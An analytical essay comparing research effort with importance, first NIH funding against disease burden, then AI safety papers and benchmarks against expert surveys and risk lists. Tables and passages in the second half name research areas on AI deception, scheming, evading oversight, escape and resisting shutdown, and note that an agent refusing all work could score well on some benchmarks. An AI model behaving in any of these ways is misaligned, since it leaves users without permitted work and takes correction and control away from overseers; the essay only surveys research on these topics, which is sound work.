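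### How the comparison works

An auditor first assigns each grant, trial or paper to a disease, which can be difficult. Until 2007, each NIH institute categorised its spending in its own way, and a single trial could count towards several diseases.

The simplest next step is to divide a disease's share of the research by its share of the burden. A ratio of 1 means the shares match. The alternative is to fit a regression line that predicts funding from burden across all the diseases. A disease's residual is its actual funding minus the funding the line predicts.

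Gillum and colleagues regressed NIH funding for each disease in 2006 on its DALYs. They took logarithms of both so that a few very large values would not dominate, and found that a disease with twice the DALYs received 37% more money on average. The shares and ratios below are calculated from their table and cover only the 29 conditions.

| Disease | DALYs (thousands) | Share of DALYs | NIH funds ($ millions) | Share of funds | Ratio | Residual ($ millions) |
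|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 583 | 2.1% | 2,902 | 24.4% | 11.5 | +2,474 |
| Depression | 4,564 | 16.6% | 335 | 2.8% | 0.17 | −719 |
| Cervical cancer | 125 | 0.46% | 97 | 0.82% | 1.8 | −113 |
| Tuberculosis | 10 | 0.04% | 150 | 1.3% | 35 | +89 |

Both methods put AIDS funding above what its burden would justify and depression funding below. Their results differ for cervical cancer, which gets nearly twice its proportional share of the money but $113 million less than the regression predicts. This happens because the fitted line is shallow. A disease with a tenth of another's burden is predicted to get about a third of the other's funding, so a low-burden disease needs much more than its proportional share to reach the line. A residual therefore measures how far a disease's funding departs from NIH's average behaviour. If NIH generally gives high-burden diseases too little, the residuals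 will not show the full shortfall.

Ratios, by contrast, can be high just because a condition's burden is small. Tuberculosis has the highest ratio of all 29 conditions because its burden in North America is tiny, but its residual is much smaller than that of AIDS.

### Two decades of NIH funding

Gross, Anderson and Powe started this line of work in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1999. They compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 1996 with six measures of disease burden (Bioprocess Online, *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny*, 1999). Incidence (the number of new cases) and prevalence (the number of people who have the disease) had no relation to funding. Deaths and years of life lost were weakly related to it. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding best, accounting for 39% of the variation between diseases.

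Between 1996 and 2006, the Institute of Medicine recommended that NIH give more weight to disease burden, and the agency's budget more than doubled. Gillum and colleagues still found that DALYs accounted for only 33% of the variation in funding in 2006. After depression, the largest shortfalls were for injuries ($691 million) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD ($613 million).

*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study again, with all three of the original researchers taking part. It covered 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Burden in 2019 accounted for 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 accounted for 88%. Changes in a disease's burden were barely correlated with changes in its funding (0.08). COPD caused 4.5% of American DALYs in 2019 and received 0.3% of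 the NIH budget, while HIV/AIDS caused 0.4% and received 7.7%.

The 88% shows that allocations tend to persist, but burden may still have mattered, since the 2008 budget could reflect older judgements about it. Harold Varmus, who directed NIH for much of the 1990s, gave a mundane reason for the persistence when he told a congressional subcommittee that grants awarded in earlier years limit the money available for new ones.

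One large exception is Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Their funding rose from $530 million to $2.4 billion between 2008 and 2019, adjusted for inflation, while their share of the burden hardly changed, so the ratio of funding to burden rose from 0.8 to 3.3. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) reports that the US government ordered the increase, and that some researchers responded by adding a reference to Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it. Some of the apparent shift in attention was therefore a change in how researchers described their grants.

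Carter and Gevorkian also show how much the share of variation explained depends on the method of calculation. They used plain percentages of burden and funding for 27 diseases, without logarithms. With HIV included, DALYs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in funding in every year they examined. Excluding HIV, the average was 13%. Without logarithms, a single disease with a small burden and very high funding can eliminate the correlation. By contrast, *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* (Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl, 2013) found that funding across 107 diseases was strongly related to deaths and hospitalisations, and that funding for clinical trials seemed to respond more than other types.

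So a single percentage isn't very informative about how closely NIH funding follows need. Gaps for particular diseases are better evidence, provided that they persist when the method and data change, as those for AIDS and COPD do. The gap for depression is less certain. Depression had the largest shortfall in 2006, but the newer estimates that Ballreich and colleagues used put its burden at 2.6 million American DALYs in 2008, not much more than half the earlier North American figure. Its funding was also no longer far from the fitted line.

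### Which harm, and whose

Advocates for a disease can choose the measure that suits them. The Los Angeles Times' *Flap Over 'Public Science'* reported that in 1997 NIH spent $2,403 per patient on AIDS research and $19.58 per patient on diabetes research. In the 2006 figures, AIDS still received about 48 times as much as diabetes per patient, but only seven times as much per DALY, because AIDS patients each lost far more healthy life. Depression received hundreds of times as much as heart disease per death, but heart disease received nearly twice as much as depression per DALY.

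Whether a disease looks overfunded also depends on whose burden is counted. Tuberculosis looks generously funded if NIH is supposed to serve Americans, but most people with tuberculosis live elsewhere. When Gillum and colleagues replaced North American burden with world burden, DALYs accounted for 30% of the variation in funding, compared with 33% before, and AIDS still received more than its burden predicted. Changing the population therefore made little difference to the overall fit, though it can reverse the conclusion about a disease that mainly affects poorer countries. A regression can't settle whether a national funder should count foreign patients equally, because that depends on the funder's purpose.

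### The world's research since 1999

The newest large comparison covers all published research, regardless of who funded it. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) made 8.6 million links between papers from 1999 to 2021 and diseases, which they sorted into 16 broad groups.

PubMed, the main index of medical papers, attaches subject headings to each article. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of about 5,000 headings matched each of 180 causes of disease. Two cardiologists on the team did the same by hand for cardiovascular disease. The model's matches classified 94.9% of the articles on cardiovascular disease correctly, compared with 67.0% for the usual method, which relies on hospital diagnosis codes. For the other disease groups, the team used a weaker check and tested whether the model identified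 papers from journals devoted to the disease.

They then measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is disease i's share of DALYs and qᵢ is its share of papers. D is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they become more different. In the invented field with 80, 15 and 5 papers, D would be 0 if the importance scores were also 80, 15 and 5, and about 0.75 if they were 30, 30 and 40. D was 0.18 for the world's research on diseases in 2021.

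Over the whole period, cancer, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had more papers than expected from their burden, while cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections, and disorders of mothers and newborns had fewer. Diabetes and kidney disease had about the expected number.

Between 1999 and 2019, D fell by about half because infectious diseases and other conditions concentrated in poorer regions were doing less harm. Each disease's share of papers barely changed over those two decades. Schmallenbach and colleagues tested what caused the fall by recalculating D in two ways. When they held each disease's share of papers at its 1999 level, D fell almost as much. When they held the burden fixed instead and let research vary, D did not fall at all. They also compared each year's burden with the papers published ten years later and found no delayed response.

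COVID-19 shows that research can shift toward a disease when people want it to, though few problems attract as much money and publicity. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the group that includes COVID-19, rose from 8% of the world's DALYs in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and their share of papers rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%.

*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, a preprint covering 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2021, reports a more hopeful result. The response of research to domestic disease burden more than doubled, though infectious, nutritional and maternal diseases remain under-studied. The two results may be compatible, because countries could be paying more attention to their own diseases while the global total, which a few research-intensive countries dominate, stays much the same. Schmallenbach and colleagues did find that one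 region, sub-Saharan Africa, had increased its relative effort on the local diseases that burden it most.

### Burden is not marginal return

Nobody can infer from a disease's burden alone how much good the next grant would do. Lichtenberg (2001), in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*, makes this precise with a model of two equally severe diseases that affect N₁ and N₂ people. The probability of finding a cure is Xᵅ, where X is the funding and α lies between 0 and 1, so that returns diminish. The split that cures the most people on average is:

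X₁ / X₂ = (N₁ / N₂)^(1/(1−α))

If α is one half, a disease with twice as many patients should get four times the money. A cure is no harder to find when more people need it, so equal spending per patient would be inefficient.

Lichtenberg then lets research be more productive for some diseases than for others. If πᵢ is the productivity of research on disease i, the best split becomes:

X₁ / X₂ = (π₁N₁ / π₂N₂)^(1/(1−α))

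If one disease has twice the burden of another but research on it is half as productive, the two should get the same funding. A gap between research and burden therefore doesn't prove that funding is misallocated.

*Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* reports that cataract and refractive disorders such as short-sightedness caused 90% of the DALYs from five eye diseases but had 53% of the papers, while glaucoma caused 5% and had 31%. Doctors can already treat cataracts with surgery and short-sightedness with glasses, so much of the remaining burden falls on people who can't get treatment. Another laboratory study of cataracts might help them very little, whereas nobody can yet restore sight lost to glaucoma. Gillum and colleagues raise a similar possibility for diseases that smoking causes, where prevention already works.

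But the objection doesn't justify the actual allocation by itself. In Lichtenberg's model, funding should rise more than in proportion to burden if research is equally productive across diseases. Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease with 1% more DALYs received only about 0.55% more money. Defending that pattern would require showing that research is generally less productive on diseases with a heavier burden. Lichtenberg suggests it might be, because some diseases are still a heavy burden as a result of past research failures, but he had no productivity data to test this.

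Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains much, because funding in 2019 followed the pattern of 2008 so closely. They find it hard to believe that diseases' relative chances of a breakthrough stayed the same for 11 years. This is a good argument against the idea that NIH keeps chasing the newest opportunities, but a weaker one against the idea that some diseases stay easier to study for decades.

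Measuring returns directly would be better. *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier* borrows a method from finance and treats reductions in disease burden as the return. In finance, an efficient frontier is the set of portfolios with the best expected return for each level of risk. But disease burden also falls for other reasons, such as cleaner water or less smoking, so the return on research remains uncertain.

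### When research succeeds

A successful treatment lowers a disease's burden, and the research that produced it then looks excessive. Perinatal conditions, which affect babies around birth, received $124 million less than predicted in 1996 and $297 million more than predicted in 2006. Gillum and colleagues attribute most of the change to a 55% drop in DALYs, since funding had only kept pace with the NIH budget. Part of that drop may be due to a change in data, because the 1999 study used burden figures for a wider group of rich countries.

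HIV/AIDS is a starker case. Between 2008 and 2019, NIH cut funding for HIV/AIDS research by 19% after inflation, but the disease's share of American DALYs fell by 40%. The ratio of its share of funding to its share of burden therefore rose from about 16 to 21, making it appear more overfunded than before.

When the burden of a neglected disease falls, the effect is the opposite: the match looks better, as happened with infectious diseases worldwide. An audit of a single year can't distinguish either case from a change in priorities, but it is possible to do so by holding one set of shares constant, as Schmallenbach and colleagues did.

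Past success explains how a gap arose but does not justify keeping it, because the next grant can only reduce harm that still exists or would otherwise return. Carter and Gevorkian suggest that breast cancer may be a case where treatment improved greatly but funding was never shifted to other diseases. There is more reason to keep funding research on an infectious disease, because it can spread again.

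### Research that belongs to no disease

About 55% of NIH spending goes to basic research, much of which nobody can credit to a particular disease. Varmus argued that spending on one disease may well help people with others. Carter and Gevorkian give examples from HIV research, where work on drugs that block viral enzymes helped lead to treatments for hepatitis C.

If officials assign basic research to diseases roughly at random, the errors will weaken the correlation between funding and burden, and a low percentage will exaggerate the mismatch. But random errors are a poor explanation for gaps that have kept the same direction for decades, as those for AIDS and COPD have. Spillovers could justify those gaps only if AIDS research helped other patients far more than COPD research would have. That is possible, but an example of a spillover from AIDS research doesn't show how large it was compared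 with what COPD research would have produced.

Schmallenbach and colleagues tested part of the objection by separating basic, applied and clinical papers. If the only problem were that basic research is hard to classify, clinical papers should have followed burden more closely, but none of the three types had adjusted to changes in burden more than the others. The exception was company-sponsored late-stage trials, which departed further from burden than research in general.

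### What makes an importance estimate independent

An estimate of a topic's importance is independent of attention if the people who produce it don't use the amount of research as an input, and if publishing more papers on the topic would not in itself raise the estimate. An independent estimate can still be wrong. For example, estimates of depression's burden changed a great deal, even though nobody counted papers on depression to produce them.

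DALYs largely meet this standard. In the United States they are based mainly on death certificates and national estimates of how many people fall ill, and publishing more papers on a disease doesn't add deaths. Research can lower the figure by finding a cure, but this doesn't make the measure circular, because the cure reduces the actual harm.

Research attention can affect estimates of disease burden, because epidemiologists rely partly on published studies to estimate how common a disease is and use models to fill in missing data. Where few people have studied a disease, especially in poor countries, the estimate of its burden is more uncertain and could be too low. Some neglected diseases would then look less neglected than they are.

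Other measures fail more clearly. When Gillum and colleagues added the revenue of each disease's charities to their model, the model explained 41% of the variation in funding, up from 33%. But charity revenue reflects public attention and lobbying, so it helps to explain where the money goes without showing that it should go there. The problem with Lichtenberg's own test is subtler. He concluded that the actual allocation of research was "pretty close" to the best one in his framework, but he inferred the weights on death and disability from the spending itself, which tends to make the spending look sensible.

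Biologists can use genome-wide surveys as a partly independent check on which genes matter. AI safety researchers have nothing like death certificates for measuring harms that have not happened. Their nearest substitute is ratings by experts, some of whom work on the topics they rate.

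## Does AI safety research follow what experts rate as important?

Since 2025, researchers have produced several measures that could serve the same purpose for AI safety as disease burden does for medicine, including expert ratings of research areas and expert estimates of how severe different risks could be. Others have compared existing work with a regulator's list of worrying capabilities or a theorist's list of unsolved problems.

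### A survey of 105 research areas

The substitute closest to what an audit needs is *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They started from a published review of open problems in language model safety and revised the list with about 15 experts, leaving out policy and governance. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one area between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025.

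Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise. For each area, they then said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
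- Tractability: an additional $10 million or so over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can't exceed 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the remaining 76.

| Rank | Area | Score | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
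| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
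| 6 | Detecting latent or unmeasured capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Metrics and evaluations for multi-agent systems | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |

The top area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues count six of the ten as concerning better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theories of how deep learning works rank lowest, with scores as low as 4.67.

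They also list nine areas that respondents considered important but much less tractable. Most involve security engineering. Access control averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and supply-chain security averaged 4.57 and 3.00. The list also includes work on how models reason and on eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows even when its answers don't reveal it.

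The tractability ratings for these areas apply only to what $10 million could do in two years. Respondents were not asked about larger efforts, such as $100 million over ten years. Even at $10 million, only two of the nine areas averaged below 3, the neutral point. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security areas.

### What the score can and cannot measure

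The score is closer to a marginal return than disease burden is, because the tractability question is about additional money. But it doesn't measure how much of the problem that money would solve. Experts rate importance on the assumption that researchers solve the problem completely, while they rate tractability only on measurable progress. Ten million dollars might produce equally measurable progress in two areas but take one halfway to a solution and the other 1% of the way.

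The score also leaves out any harm the research might do. The top-ranked area was the study of how capabilities emerge, and one respondent worried that this research would help people build dangerous capabilities, which could cancel out its safety benefit.

A five-point scale also compresses differences. The highest score is 4.6 times the lowest, whereas depression caused more than 400 times as many DALYs as tuberculosis in the North American figures. Nobody knows whether solving the top area would prevent five times or five thousand times as much harm as solving the bottom one. The ratings can at best rank areas, so an auditor can't divide an area's share of papers by its share of importance, the way researchers do for diseases.

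Even the order of the areas is uncertain, because six of the top ten had only three or four importance ratings. Three people rated CBRN evaluations, and their average of 4.67 means two gave a 5 and one gave a 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the area would have dropped from second place to fourteenth. Detecting latent capabilities had the most raters, 16, and they largely agreed, but sampling error alone still gives its score a 95% range of about 17 to 20, which covers the scores of most of the top 15 areas.

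The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues meant to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged below 4 on tractability. Two qualifying areas, pluralistic value alignment and an area on transparency and communication protocols, are missing. This barely affects the general pattern, but it would matter to someone using the list to choose grants.

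### Comparing the ratings with the paper counts

Three of the survey's top five areas are evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while most of its interpretability areas are in the lower half of the ranking. The post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports the AI Safety Research Tracker's counts, which assign 55 of 2,328 conference papers to dangerous-capability evaluations and 657 to interpretability. Taken at face value, these counts mean that researchers write about 12 times as many papers on interpretability, even though experts rate it lower.

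The table below extends this comparison to the nine tracker topics that have reasonably close counterparts in the survey. The topics were matched and the averages calculated for this comparison, and someone else might match the areas differently.

| Tracker topic | Papers | Closest survey areas (rank out of 76) | Average importance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Validating and applying methods (13), developmental interpretability (50), foundations (55), features and circuits (60) | 3.7 | 13.1 |
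| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Poisoning and backdoors (36), jailbreaks and prompt injections (51), perturbed inputs (65) | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Debate (32), eliciting human preferences (43), iterated distillation and amplification (47), recursive reward modelling (63), training on AI feedback (69) | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | CBRN (2), deception and scheming (3), cyber (5) | 4.6 | 19.8 |
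| Monitoring | 53 | Oversight and monitoring of agents (4) | 4.7 | 19.7 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Metrics (7), security (8), emergent behaviour (11), collusion (17), network effects (18) | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Decision theory (53), embedded agency (59), causal incentives (71) | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| Control | 9 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models (15) | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Model organisms | 5 | Simplified model organisms (22) | 4.1 | 15.7 |

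The three topics with the most papers all have lower average scores than the next three. Across all nine topics, the rank correlation between number of papers and average score is −0.15, and between number of papers and importance it is −0.20. If each topic gets the score of its best-rated area instead of the average, the correlation with number of papers is 0.08. With only nine topics, a correlation would need to be around 0.7 or −0.7 to rule out chance. The table therefore doesn't show that higher-rated topics get either more or fewer papers.

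A weak correlation between a topic's score and its number of papers doesn't prove bias. If the score measured marginal return, a well-run field would keep moving effort until every topic scored about the same, and the number of papers would then be unrelated to the score. Large differences in scores between topics would suggest a problem, provided the raters are right.

The nine topics also cover only 56% of the tracker's papers. Alignment training, with 457 papers, overlaps several survey areas but doesn't match any group of them well. Red-teaming and safeguards have the same problem. The tracker has no topic for the survey's top area. Its classifier might well have labeled papers on scaling as general capabilities research, which the safety count excludes.

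The match is also loose for interpretability. Its survey areas rank from 13th to 60th, and the tracker doesn't record how many of the 657 papers fall under each. The field is doing what the experts favour if most of these papers test whether interpretability methods work and apply them to real problems, but not if most of them analyse circuits.

Evaluation papers can end up under several headings too. The tracker has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, or 92 if all its papers on scheming and deception and on biorisk are added. Interpretability would still have seven times as many. But the gap can look much smaller when papers are classified differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 203 papers on the "science of evaluations", compared with 119 on automated interpretability and 66 on circuit analysis. Not all of the 203 are about dangerous capabilities,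 because the category includes methods for testing models in general. Still, these counts give little reason to think that the field neglects evaluation.

### The evaluations that conferences never see

A company that tests whether its new model can help someone make a weapon usually publishes the result in a report on that model, if at all. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. Government institutes also publish many of their evaluations as reports, though some of their work reaches conferences. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a notice from the British government's AI Security Institute, announces ten papers at that year's conference, on subjects from safeguards against misuse to loss of control.

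If the count missed a hundred evaluation papers, adding them would bring the topic close to scalable oversight, but matching interpretability would take about 600. Interpretability has about 12 times as many papers as evaluations, but only about 1.3 times as many people in the September 2025 list of safety organisations. The staff figures are rough, and evaluation organisations don't work only on dangerous capabilities. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue from conference papers that the whole field neglects evaluations.

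O'Brien and colleagues argue that dangerous-capability evaluations are underfunded relative to their importance, but they didn't measure spending on any area. Their direct evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured these approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck.

The trend in conference papers is also inconclusive. Silva found that interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. This looks like a shift towards the practical work that survey respondents preferred, but much of the growth was in red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards for chat models, and defending against jailbreaks ranked only 51st in the survey.

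### Who rated what

The survey's ratings are much less independent of research attention than disease-burden estimates are. O'Brien and colleagues chose publications as examples of work in each area, and recruited chiefly by inviting each publication's first author and some co-authors. They then asked people to rate areas that matched their expertise. An area with no literature would have had no authors to invite, and might not have been on the list. Respondents suggested 16 directions that were missing from it.

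Researchers may favour their own work when they rate research areas. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal that there are good opportunities to fund, but one would also expect it from people who have chosen to spend their careers on these areas. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own topics.

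But self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The people who rated deep learning theory had chosen it as a category they knew, yet they gave some of its areas an average importance of 2. Interpretability raters were also fairly harsh about interpretability.

A subtler problem is that different people rated different areas. The three people who rated the importance of CBRN evaluations may not have been among the seven who rated circuit analysis, and one group may have been more generous or more worried about AI than the other. Epidemiologists define a lost healthy year the same way for every disease, but nothing ensured that a 5 from one group of raters meant the same as a 5 from another. If all 53 respondents had also rated the same ten areas, O'Brien and colleagues could have checked for such differences and adjusted the scores.

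Some areas are missing from the ranking because too few people rated them, so their absence is not evidence that they matter less. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models, as well as evaluations of AI systems' ability to do AI research.

### Security leaders and their priorities

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) covers a narrower subject and draws on the views of more senior people. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and held an expert workshop. More than 20 people helped rank possible projects by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness.

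A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance. Sharing information about incidents came second, and permission frameworks for AI agents came third. Confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and data while they are in use, came fourth. The ranking for cost-effectiveness starts with an online hub of security resources, specifications for red-teaming, and playbooks for responding to incidents. Only two of the top six for cost-effectiveness, information sharing and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, are also in the top ten for importance.

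This supports one result of the larger survey. Its respondents rated confidential computing 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability, and protecting model weights 4.50 and 3.25. Both groups think that securing AI systems matters a great deal and that some of the most important work is expensive. Neither conference count has a topic for hardware security or protecting weights, so the counts can't show whether researchers neglect these areas. Much of that work would appear at security conferences or be done inside companies.

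The ranking has its own conflict of interest. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI developers and governments. Red-teaming specifications came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh for importance. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. That reduces the concern, but recommendations that would expand a company's market still need support from researchers with no financial stake in them.

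### How experts rate the risks

Surveys can also ask experts about the harm itself, without asking about research. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts who assessed 24 risks using the Delphi method, which collects judgements over several rounds to see where people agree. For each risk, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

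The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists the risks for which that chance would stay at or above 10% even with cost-effective precautions. It was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

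These figures are much less reliable than disease statistics. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the probability implied is lower. For example, MIT's category of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and cyber-offence, which also have a category of their own. The estimates also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe, because $100 billion in damage is far more likely than a million deaths.

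This survey is more independent of research attention than O'Brien and colleagues' survey, because participants rated harms rather than the research areas they work in. They were still AI experts, though, and many became co-authors of the study. Because they rated only harms, the ratings also leave out tractability. Competitive dynamics may be one of the worst risks, but another machine learning paper might not reduce that risk.

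The MIT survey shows how much the other ratings depend on their scope. O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance, so competition between companies couldn't appear in their ranking. They did list one technical area on preventing AI from concentrating power, but it was among the 29 with too few ratings. The tracker has 26 papers on policy and governance, or 1.1%. That share seems very low if centralised power really is one of the five most severe risks, but political scientists, lawyers and economists also study it, and they rarely publish at ICML.

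### Benchmarks and the EU's list of capabilities

An auditor can also check how much of a regulator's list existing work covers, instead of asking experts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet the requirements of the AI Act. It lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that developers should assess. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) mapped 194,955 questions from six benchmarks onto this list. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the questions, after comparing it with human experts on a sample of 597. Agreement was good (kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).

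On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to hallucinate. Across all benchmarks, only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested CBRN capabilities and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. Nearly 60% of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and another 30% from BBQ, a test of social bias. Neither was designed to test self-replication. Prandi and colleagues reviewed what five leading developers used, and their initial list included biosecurity tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but they left these tests out of the six benchmarks. Their result therefore supports their conclusion that public benchmarks are not enough on their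 own to assess the risks named in the Code, but it can't show that nobody tests for those risks.

Counting questions is also an odd way to measure attention. Most of the questions counted under hallucination come from MMLU, where any factual question qualifies because a wrong answer could be a hallucination. Of the 844 questions counted under loss of control, 813 qualify because they concern misalignment, and these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A test of whether an agent can copy itself to another computer might take weeks to build but would count as one question.

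A newer review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), examined 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 that test whether agents behave safely when they can use tools or take actions. It rates coverage of autonomy and control risks as moderate to high, and coverage of multi-agent risks as high. Bench-2-CoP, by contrast, found no questions about evading oversight or colluding with other AI systems. The results differ partly because the number of agent benchmarks grew fastest in 2025, and partly because the newer review examined benchmarks better suited to measuring these risks.

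Li and colleagues still see a skew in the 40 benchmarks they reviewed. Only six directly test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, while 13 test its response to an environment containing something malicious, such as instructions hidden in a web page. But Li and colleagues sort the benchmarks into five sources of pressure, so an even split would give each source eight. Six is a little below that, and only four benchmarks test responses to requests from a malicious user. Calling six too few assumes that an agent's own tendencies deserve more than an even share, and Li and colleagues give no estimate of importance to support this.

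Its evidence on quality is more worrying, because a risk can have plenty of benchmarks and still lack a good test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means there is no overall agreement. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks test different risks, but a developer could pick the one on which its model looks safest. Only five of the 40 benchmarks run agents in containers with real tools or on live systems. Another problem is that 24 of the 40 don't measure whether the agent is still useful, so an agent that refused to do anything could score well on them.

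### Thirteen theoretical problems

The last measure of importance comes from people who worry about AI systems far more capable than today's. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the research agendas that could help with each of 13 problems from a list that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
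| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Capable agents converge on goals such as self-preservation | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
| Accepting correction or shutdown goes against an agent's goals | 6 |
| Making drastic interventions fair and sane | 4 |
| Humans can't bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
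| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Plans to prevent catastrophe may be too complex to understand | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems, so the table's 128 links between agendas and problems come from about 70 agendas. The top three problems have 62% of the links. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, each link is the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. The table therefore shows what researchers hope to achieve, and a problem with 29 agendas may be no closer to being solved than one with three.

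The number of agendas is also a poor measure of effort, since a handful of people with an unusual idea count the same as a large research programme at several companies. Some of the counts are also lower because the review excludes policy and international agreements, which is where someone worried about a rival deploying an unsafe superintelligence first would probably look for solutions.

Even the problem with no agendas listed under it is weak evidence of neglect. This problem is that humans may be unable to check a plan that would work. Research on scalable oversight tackles much the same difficulty, so the reviewers could reasonably have linked some of it to this problem, and a single link would have filled the gap. Instead, they listed 26 agendas under the neighbouring problem of fooling human supervisors. The gap might also exist because researchers reject the problem's assumption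 that somebody will have to carry out one drastic plan to prevent catastrophe.

### When the yardstick decides the verdict

The importance estimates agree best on dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents and the MIT experts both put these near the top, and the EU's Code requires developers to assess several of them. This agreement is some evidence that dangerous capabilities are important, although the three sources are not fully independent, because these people read many of the same reports. The measures of attention disagree. Dangerous capabilities get little space at machine learning conferences and almost none in general benchmarks, but the Shallow Review, which includes blog posts as well as papers, found so much work on evaluations that it gave them a top-level section. The evidence supports the claim that academic conferences give dangerous-capability evaluations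 little space, but not that the field as a whole neglects them.

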